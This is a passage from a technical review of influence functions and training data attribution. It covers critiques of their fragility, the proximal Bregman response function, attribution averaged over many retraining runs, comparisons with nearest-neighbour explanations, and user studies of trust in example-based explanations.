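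These results are compatible with the good agreement for small networks. Koh and Liang continued training from the same parameters, so their check did not test the effect of different starting parameters. A score can correctly predict how one trained network would respond to a removal even if another network, trained on the same data, would respond differently. The claim that an example is responsible for a prediction would then be true for the first network but could be false for its replacement, even if both give the same label.

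The training images ranked most influential for a prediction can change even when the network stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues made imperceptible changes to test photographs, and on average these changes replaced most of the top five training images.

### Objections to the fragility results

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each kind of network. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation with retraining, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of repeats and statistical tests. They confirmed that weight decay helps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their results agreed with those of Basu and colleagues, and the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

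Epifano and colleagues repeated Basu and colleagues' Iris experiment with some changes. They removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed the most influential ones. They also computed the scores from the last layer alone and retrained only that layer, which makes the problem close to logistic regression however deep the rest of the network is. Depth may therefore matter more in a check that retrains every layer.

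Epifano and colleagues also object to using rank correlation to measure agreement. They show two plots with rank correlations of about 0.85. In the Iris plot, the estimated changes closely follow the measured ones except in scale. In the MNIST plot, the estimated and measured changes differ substantially. Rank correlation can therefore be high even when the predicted effects have large errors.

Their third objection concerns warm starts. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network left the minimum where it had started. Influence functions describe small movements around that minimum, so they can't predict what happens after such a jump. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the method of checking the explanations is flawed, so there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. By the same reasoning,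 a good result from this method would not be convincing evidence that they are accurate. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where the procedure fails.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They argue that influence functions for neural networks give accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. They divide the difference between a score and cold-start retraining into five parts:

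- **Warm-start gap:** the formula describes changes near the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum.
- **Proximity gap:** damping penalizes movement away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, retraining also improves the fit to all the other examples.
- **Linearization error:** the formula treats the response to a removal as a straight line.
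- **Solver error:** methods such as the stochastic recursion only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

They measured each part by how much it changed the networks' outputs, across models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference. For most of the neural networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relation between network depth and the size of these parts.

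The first three are differences in what the two procedures measure, so Bae and colleagues define a new target that leaves them out. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) starts from the trained network, with parameters θ_s, and finds the parameters θ that minimize

**average of D(f(θ, x_j), f(θ_s, x_j)) − (1/n) · L_i(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖²**

Here f is the network's output, L_i is the loss on the removed example and λ is the damping. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on a training example has moved from its old value. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second favors a worse fit to the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. The PBRF therefore describes how the network would change if it unlearned one example but otherwise behaved as before.

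A model with one parameter illustrates the difference. Suppose θ is the model's prediction for every input, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and the target. The 100 training targets average 10, but training stopped early at θ = 8. One example has a target of 18. Removing it and training to the new minimum gives θ = 9.92, an increase of 1.92 that comes almost entirely from finishing the training. The influence estimate and the PBRF without damping both give a change of −0.10. If both models had trained to their minimum, removing the example would have changed θ by −0.08, which is much closer to the influence estimate than to the 1.92 increase measured from the unfinished model.

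Bae and colleagues then trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random training images, one at a time. The table gives rank correlations between influence scores and three measures of the effect on test loss. The MLP is a network with two fully connected hidden layers.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
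| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining from scratch are all close to zero. They are lower than most of those Basu and colleagues found, perhaps partly because random images have smaller effects than the most influential ones. The correlations with the PBRF are much higher, though only moderate for LeNet.

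This agreement follows partly from the definitions, because the influence score is a linear approximation of the PBRF and both include the same damping. Increasing the damping therefore changes both. The high correlations show that the approximation is accurate, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which does not require predicting the results of retraining exactly.

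This result narrows what it means to call a training example responsible for a prediction. A high influence score indicates that the network as trained relies on the example for its prediction, but does not establish that the network would have predicted something different if it had been trained without the example.

Schioppa and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examine five assumptions behind influence functions, concerning convexity, numerical stability, the course of training and the divergence of parameters. They find that most of these can be dealt with, but that parameter divergence limits what the scores can predict. They use BERT and ResNet models to illustrate that influence fades as training continues, even when training involves no randomness.

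An example's influence score may therefore be a poor guide to the result of full retraining. But Schioppa and colleagues also found that a few more training steps on influential examples corrected wrong predictions. This is better evidence for using the scores to adjust an existing model, as Guo and colleagues did with FastIF, than for using them to reconstruct how the model reached its prediction.

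### Influence across many training runs

Work from 2025 and 2026 includes the noise in the definition of influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a trained network as a random draw from the networks that the same data could have produced, and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outputs over many runs. An example could make the output vary much more from run to run without changing its average. They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss, as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of an example through the steps of training. This gives influence functions some theoretical basis for neural networks, but for claims about many possible networks rather than a single one.

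The simplest such quantity is the effect of removing an example, averaged over many random seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes this as an average treatment effect, which is what a medical trial estimates for a drug. The effect under a single seed may be far from the average, as a single patient's response may be in a trial.

*LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check on the language model GPT2-small. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each left out one of 50 randomly chosen examples, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order. The rank correlation between the measured effects of removing examples and the scores from LoGRA, an influence method that compresses gradients, averaged 0.36 over 487 test queries, with an interval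 from 0.35 to 0.38.

This is clear evidence of a relationship for single, randomly chosen examples in a language model, where earlier checks with a few retraining runs often found none. But 0.36 is low. The scores would put many pairs of training examples in the wrong order, so a statement that one example mattered more than another would often be false.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains how noise lowers such correlations and how to correct for it. Suppose that the true average effects of different removals have variance V and that each retraining run adds independent noise with variance N. If researchers average R runs for each removal, then

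**measured correlation = true correlation · √(V / (V + N/R))**

If the noise variance is nine times the variance of the true effects, one run per removal would give perfect scores a measured correlation of only 0.32, while 50 runs would give them 0.92. With an estimate of the noise variance, a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 can undo this reduction without so many runs.

The same reasoning applies to Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results. On digits, the effects of removing an image had a Pearson correlation of 0.043 between networks with different starting parameters. Even a perfect predictor of the average effect could then have a correlation of only about 0.21 (the square root of 0.043) with a single retraining run. If the noise is that large, a low correlation with one run is weak evidence against the scores, though it doesn't support them either. The scores also varied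 between runs.

Researchers can also make effects easier to measure by removing more data at once. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train several networks on each, and compare the average result with the sum of the individual scores. The rank correlation between the two is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). A high LDS shows that the scores predict the effects of large changes to the data, but, like the BERT check, it is less direct evidence about the few examples in an explanation.

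Two training points can also have the same average effect but differ in ways that matter. *f-INE* gives an example in which removing one point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the other raises it by 1 percent in one run out of ten. Someone who retrains once would usually see a gain only from removing the first point, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

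The paper therefore defines influence through a statistical test that compares many training runs with an example to many without it. The example is influential if the test loss from one run makes it easy to tell which group the run came from. Under conditions that apply to long training runs, a number μ describes how far apart the two groups are, as if they were bell curves of width 1 with centres μ apart. The best guess from one run would be wrong 48 percent of the time if μ = 0.1 and 7 percent if μ = 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

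An example counts as responsible only if the effect of removing it stands out from the ordinary variation between runs. Estimating μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs, so f-INE estimates it in one run from products of test and training gradients. In a test on MNIST, swapping the order of the first two images of one class greatly changed the older influence scores of one of them, while f-INE scores were mostly consistent across seeds. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, so they also need to be compared with retraining.

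*MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead removes the randomness. It points out that conventional attribution predicts what a newly initialized model would do on average without an example. If one fixes every random choice, the output depends only on how much weight each training example has, and differentiating through the training steps gives the exact influence for that model. This is closer to what users mean when they ask why this model made this prediction. How well the result predicts the effect of actually removing examples depends on the training settings, because some make the output change much less smoothly with the data than others. The score also covers only the part of training that one differentiates through, so it would miss any effect an example had earlier.

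## Comparing influence with simpler methods and testing it on users

Retraining can show whether a training example affected a prediction, but not whether a faster search would have found an equally good example or whether the example helps the person who sees it. Both questions matter to anyone who plans to display training examples as explanations, since a nearest-neighbour search takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to compute an influence score.

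### Three minimal tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing the training example that best explains a prediction in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (2020). They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on each of six datasets (two of images, two of text and two tables of measurements). They repeated every test ten times, with 500 randomly chosen test inputs each time.

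The model randomization test ranks the training examples twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. The two rankings should be almost unrelated, because an explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicted.

For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly grouped the original classes into two new ones, A and B, and trained models to predict only A or B. If cats and frogs both belong to A, the top-ranked training example for a cat should still be a cat. The table gives the average share of test inputs that passed.

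| Measure | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence (ℓ-relative) | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient product | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |
| Feature cosine, last layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Feature distance, last layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Feature cosine, all layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
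| Feature product, last layer | Failed | 58% | 28% |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | Failed | 67% | 62% |

The features are the values a network computes in its hidden layers. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests.

Even random numbers or very noisy scores would pass the randomization test. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that influence rankings from two *trained* networks can also be almost unrelated, so a low correlation between a trained network's rankings and an untrained one's is only weak evidence for raw influence.

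Raw influence did worst on image networks. The training example it ranked highest belonged to the predicted class for 9 percent of MNIST digits and 10 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, about what a random choice among ten classes would give. Hanawa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradients, which also lets a single outlier top many lists. On CIFAR-10, raw influence and gradient products repeatedly picked the few images with extremely large gradients, whatever their class.

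Relative influence removes the advantage of length and averaged 78 percent, but it reached only 12 to 13 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 69 to 100 percent on the other data sets. When Hanawa and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and again took the cosine, the CIFAR-10 figure rose to between 93 and 99 percent. The estimate of the inverse Hessian, not the normalization, therefore probably caused the low result.

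### Why gradient cosine agrees with the label

Gradient cosine has an advantage in the class test because it uses the labels of both examples. In a two-class logistic regression, the loss gradient is −y·q·x, so gradient cosine reduces to

**y_test · y_i · cos(x_test, x_i)**

where y_test is the predicted label. Pixel values are never negative, so the result is negative for every training image with the other label. The top image therefore always has the predicted label, and it is the nearest neighbour, by angle, among the images with that label. Someone could get the same image by setting the other class aside and searching for similar pictures.

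With more than two classes, the product of the labels becomes cos(r_test, r_i), where r is the model's list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. This factor is never negative when two examples have the same label and is often negative when their labels differ. By itself, it did no better than chance in the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient also matters.

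Although feature similarity ignores the training labels, its top example had the predicted class 88 or 89 percent of the time. Simply restricting the search to examples with that label would raise the figure to 100 percent. On the largest network in the study, a MobileNetV2 with 2.2 million parameters, feature cosine reached 100 percent without this restriction, compared with 99 percent for gradient cosine. Hanawa and colleagues could not include influence functions for this network because the inverse Hessian took too long to compute.

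The subclass test is more informative, since the labels A and B don't distinguish a cat from a frog. Gradient cosine scored 11 or 12 points higher than the last-layer features, but this lead is modest because its success rate had a standard deviation of about 20 points across data sets and models.

### A dog as the reason for "fish"

The class and subclass tests measure plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues say. They call an explanation nonsensical if it justifies the label "cat" with a picture of a dog. But a dog image can help a model recognize a fish, as the earlier arithmetic with the inverse Hessian showed, and a method that correctly reports this influence fails the class test.

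Logistic regression on MNIST shows how large the conflict can be. Koh and Liang found that influence scores for such a model closely match the results of retraining. In Hanawa and colleagues' test, the image ranked highest by raw influence had the predicted label only 26 percent of the time. If their scores were as accurate as Koh and Liang's, the image whose removal would do the most harm usually showed a digit other than the predicted one. Hanawa and colleagues did not compare their scores with retraining, so errors in the scores could explain part of the mismatch.

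The same problem arises when a method gives the same explanation for many predictions. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measures influence by training a finished model further instead of using a formula. In a subset of the film-review sentences in SST-2, the same two training sentences were the most influential for almost every test sentence. A user would find these repeated explanations useless, even though they came from measured effects rather than a faulty approximation.

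The subclass test can also penalize an accurate explanation. If a network learned only to tell animals from vehicles, a frog may be as good a reason for the label "animal" as a cat. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that every explanation would fail the test for a model that ignores subclasses. They plotted the hidden layers of their networks and found some grouping by subclass in all of them, though it was vague for CIFAR-10 and the news articles.

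There is still a good case for these tests when the explanations are for end users. Hanawa and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A photograph of a dog given as the reason for the label "fish" looks like a mistake even when the label is right. Users can't see from the photograph how the dog helped, so they may reject a correct prediction.

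A user who wants to compare a case with earlier ones is better off seeing a fish. The display should describe the fish as a similar training example, not as the cause of the prediction.

The class test has another drawback for end users because it uses the *predicted* label. If a model mistakes a fish for a dog, a method that passes the test returns a training image of a dog. Feature similarity and gradient cosine tend to pick a dog that resembles the fish, which makes the error look more reasonable.

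### When the inverse Hessian changes nothing

Gradient products and gradient cosine leave out the inverse Hessian, the slowest part of an influence score to compute. Whether this matters depends on how much the inverse Hessian changes the direction of the gradients.

In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) found that multiplying a training image's gradient g by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ barely changed its direction. They wanted a quick substitute for influence in a detector of adversarial images, and trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. They compared g with H⁻¹g for 1,000 random training images. The cosine between the two was 0.9998 on average and never below 0.9993, so the angle was about one degree on average and two at most. The original gradient was between 99 and 107 times as long as the transformed one, so the influence scores were close to gradient products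 divided by 100.

Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ doesn't change its direction only if the gradient is an eigenvector of H. For 1,000 different gradients to keep their directions, the loss must curve about equally in every direction they span. Dhaliwal and Shintre suggest that the gradients may lie in a space where the loss curves this evenly, and write that they don't know the cause.

The calculation offers a simpler explanation. It used an approximation based on Hessian-vector products, which can behave like division by a constant when damping is strong or the calculation stops early. An effective damping of 100, the default in Neosapience's code, would give the observed ratio, and curvatures between about −1 and 7 would explain its range. Stopping the stochastic recursion after about 100 steps at a scale of 10,000 would give about the same ratio in flat directions.

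Either setting would produce the result even if the true curvature varied widely. The experiment therefore shows that the computed scores were nearly the same as gradient products, but not that the exact inverse Hessian would have left the ranking unchanged. In some tests against retraining, such as the digits experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Hessian has made a considerable difference.

### Nearest neighbours on text

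In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about BERT. They trained it on SST-2 and on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the two data sets Han and colleagues had used. They scored 500 training examples for each of 100 test inputs and compared the rankings.

Raw influence and gradient products gave similar rankings of the examples, and so did relative influence and gradient cosine. Normalization therefore changed the ranking more than the Hessian did. Scores from the top five layers also agreed closely with scores from the last layer alone. The warning about settings applies here too, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a large scale to make the recursion converge.

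Rankings by feature similarity correlated only modestly with the gradient rankings. Labels may explain part of this, because the last layer's gradient cosine is the feature cosine multiplied by a factor for label agreement. A very similar example with the opposite label therefore ranks at the top by feature similarity but at the bottom by gradient cosine. The two lists can then share many of their top examples and still have a low overall correlation.

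Pezeshkpour and colleagues next removed the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs, retrained the model, and measured the change in the probability of the originally predicted label. They also took 1,000 pairs from HANS, the diagnostic set for the word-overlap shortcut. For test pairs that the model had wrongly labelled entailment, they measured how much the premise and hypothesis overlapped in the top ten training pairs. All scores in the table come from the last layer, and the changes are in percentage points.

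| Examples chosen by | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed | Overlap for HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.8 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −2.9 | 40% |
| Raw influence | −5.4 | −52.6 | −4.2 | −40.7 | 44% |
| Gradient product | −5.8 | −51.6 | −2.2 | −44.6 | 44% |
| Relative influence | −7.1 | −53.7 | −6.8 | −34.7 | 56% |
| Gradient cosine | −8.2 | −52.8 | −3.0 | −27.9 | 56% |
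| Feature distance | −2.8 | −54.0 | −10.2 | −26.6 | 57% |
| Feature cosine | −7.2 | −43.0 | −8.8 | −30.6 | 56% |

For groups of 500 examples, every method found ones that mattered far more than random ones. On SST-2, the simplest method, feature distance, did as well as any. On MNLI, raw influence and gradient products did best, which supports using gradients to find a large group of examples that the prediction depends on.

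The results for removing 50 examples are more relevant to someone who reads only a short list of influential examples. On MNLI, removing the 50 training examples with the highest raw influence had no more effect than removing 50 random ones, while removing the 50 nearest neighbours lowered the probability by 9 or 10 points. Random removals varied by about 2 points, so this difference is probably real, though it comes from just 50 test inputs.

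In the HANS column, raw influence and gradient products returned pairs with hardly more overlap than a random choice, while their normalized versions did as well as the nearest neighbours. Similarity in sentence-BERT, which had not been trained on the task, gave only 39 to 41 percent. The useful neighbours therefore depended on what BERT had learned during fine-tuning rather than on general similarity of meaning.

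Scoring one test sentence with the top five layers took about 5 minutes on a 2015 graphics card, while the last-layer score took less than 0.01 seconds and feature similarity less than 0.0001 seconds. For all 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, the top-five-layer score would take about 6 days and feature similarity less than 0.2 seconds. Nearest neighbours are therefore the better starting point for explaining a text classifier, and influence functions are worth using only if they reveal something that the neighbours miss.

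### Trust in predictions about water pipes

None of these comparisons involved users. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, showed influential training examples to 22 people, mainly researchers and students, and measured their trust. The participants played a water company manager deciding whether to replace a pipe. In each task they learned that a model predicted the pipe would fail within a year, and that the model was either 90 or 55 percent accurate.

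In each task, participants saw one of four displays before deciding: the ten training pipes with the highest influence on the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both groups, or no pipes. Each pipe appeared as a line across axes for age, size, length and past failures, with thicker lines showing more influence. Every participant completed 16 tasks, two for each combination of accuracy and display, and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

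With the 90 percent model, trust was significantly higher when participants saw the top ten pipes than when they saw none or only the bottom ten. Showing both sets of pipes also raised trust compared with showing none. With the 55 percent model, showing pipes made no significant difference to trust. *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports the same pattern.

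Zhou and colleagues also recorded skin conductance and blood volume pulse and found that some features of both signals were lower when participants using the accurate model saw the top and bottom pipes together. They propose using such signals as indicators of trust but don't show that participants made better decisions.

The participants already knew each model's accuracy, and they trusted the 90 percent model more even without examples, so the results do not establish that influential examples help people trust good models and not bad ones. Zhou and colleagues did not analyse whether participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so trust could have increased equally for both.

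The study also lacks a comparison with nearest neighbours. Zhou and colleagues think the top pipes raised trust because they resembled the pipe in question, and a similarity search would find such pipes without influence functions. The bottom ten are a poor choice to represent irrelevant pipes, because in a ranking by signed score, irrelevant examples lie in the middle and those at both ends have a strong influence.

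### More trust and better judgement

Examples can increase a user's trust in a model while making her worse at spotting its errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is right about 90 of 100 pipes and wrong about 10. Without examples, a manager accepts 80 of the correct predictions and 6 of the wrong ones. With examples, she accepts 88 and 9. She trusts the model more, and if rejecting a wrong prediction always leads to the right decision, her right decisions also rise from 84 to 89. But she now catches only one of the model's ten errors instead of four. A study that measured only trust or only correct decisions would miss this.

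Experiments suggest that explaining predictions with similar examples can mislead users. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people who judged a digit classifier. People who saw earlier cases that explained each classification considered the classifier's mistakes more correct than people who saw no examples did. Trust fell once the error rate exceeded about 4 percent.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in a series of controlled studies. Examples made errors seem "less incorrect" but did not improve trust in the system. In both cases the examples came from a case-based method paired with the network, not from influence functions. But the studies tested the kind of explanation that scores well on the identical class test, and a convincing match can apparently lead people to judge a wrong answer less harshly.

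Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a neural network tries to recognize people's sketches. They showed users normative examples, which are training drawings of the object the user was asked to draw, and comparative examples, which are similar training drawings from other classes.

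When the network failed to recognize a sketch, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

These are ratings of how users felt. Seeing several standard drawings of a cat may help a person draw one that the network accepts, which would be a benefit, but a higher opinion of the network just after it has failed is not evidence of better judgement. Comparative examples may be more useful to someone who needs to know where the network goes wrong, even if they make it look worse. Bacha and George describe a similar role for negative attribution scores, which can mark training examples that the model treats as similar to the test input but that have a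 different label.

The small user study of training-feature attribution came closer to testing users' judgement, because participants had to find planted faults. Seeing influential reviews without highlighted words hardly helped them.

### User research from 2023 to 2026

Later studies pay more attention to what people can do with an explanation. *I-CEE* (2023) chooses training images to suit a user's expertise and aims to help the user anticipate the model's predictions. This is a stricter goal than trust, since a user who believes every answer can't predict the model's errors. The images are chosen to help the user understand the model, so they may not be the ones with the most influence on a single prediction.

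*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that studies of explanations have had mixed results in many domains. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people judge when to rely on a prediction. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares similar examples with saliency maps in baggage screening and tracks how trust changes with the severity of the system's errors.

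In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) started from the needs of users instead of a method. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and autonomous driving, six of them developers. The interviews suggested that the main audience for explanations by training data is developers rather than the people who use a finished model. Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 developers.

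The developers wanted reliable, stable explanations that they could adapt to their own hunches while debugging. They generally preferred to see the influence of groups of training examples rather than single ones. Most research had concentrated instead on estimating faster what happens when one example is removed. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier work on training data attribution that had asked users what they needed.

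These preferences fit the technical evidence fairly well. The effect of one example is often too small to separate from the noise of retraining, while the effect of a group is easier to measure. Stability is harder to provide because rankings can change with the random seed. The two samples are small, and what people say they want may differ from what helps them, so the study is more useful for suggesting research questions than for answering them.

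### How researchers use influence now

Researchers now use influence mostly to study what language models learn from their data, and less often to explain a single label to a user. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages for smaller models often just shared words with the output, while those for larger models were related to it more abstractly. They also found that text stating a relation in one order had little influence on a prompt that reversed the order. This result predicted that a model trained on "A is B" would often fail to learn "B is A", and other researchers confirmed it by fine-tuning models on such sentences.

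Other current projects trace factual answers, grammatical knowledge or harmful responses back to training text. A generated sentence has no class, so the identical class test has no direct equivalent here. Researchers instead check whether the top passages contain the fact or construction in question. This check has the same weakness as the class test, since a passage can influence the output without containing either. Researchers can also use it to compare influence scores with methods that need less computation. In the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, a keyword search did better than influence scores on reflexive pronouns.

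Tests of faithfulness have become more common. Dai and colleagues' removal experiment and Chang and colleagues' extra training step both directly measure the effect of the selected text. Tests with users remain much rarer, and researchers such as Bacha and George still judge by eye whether the selected examples make sense.
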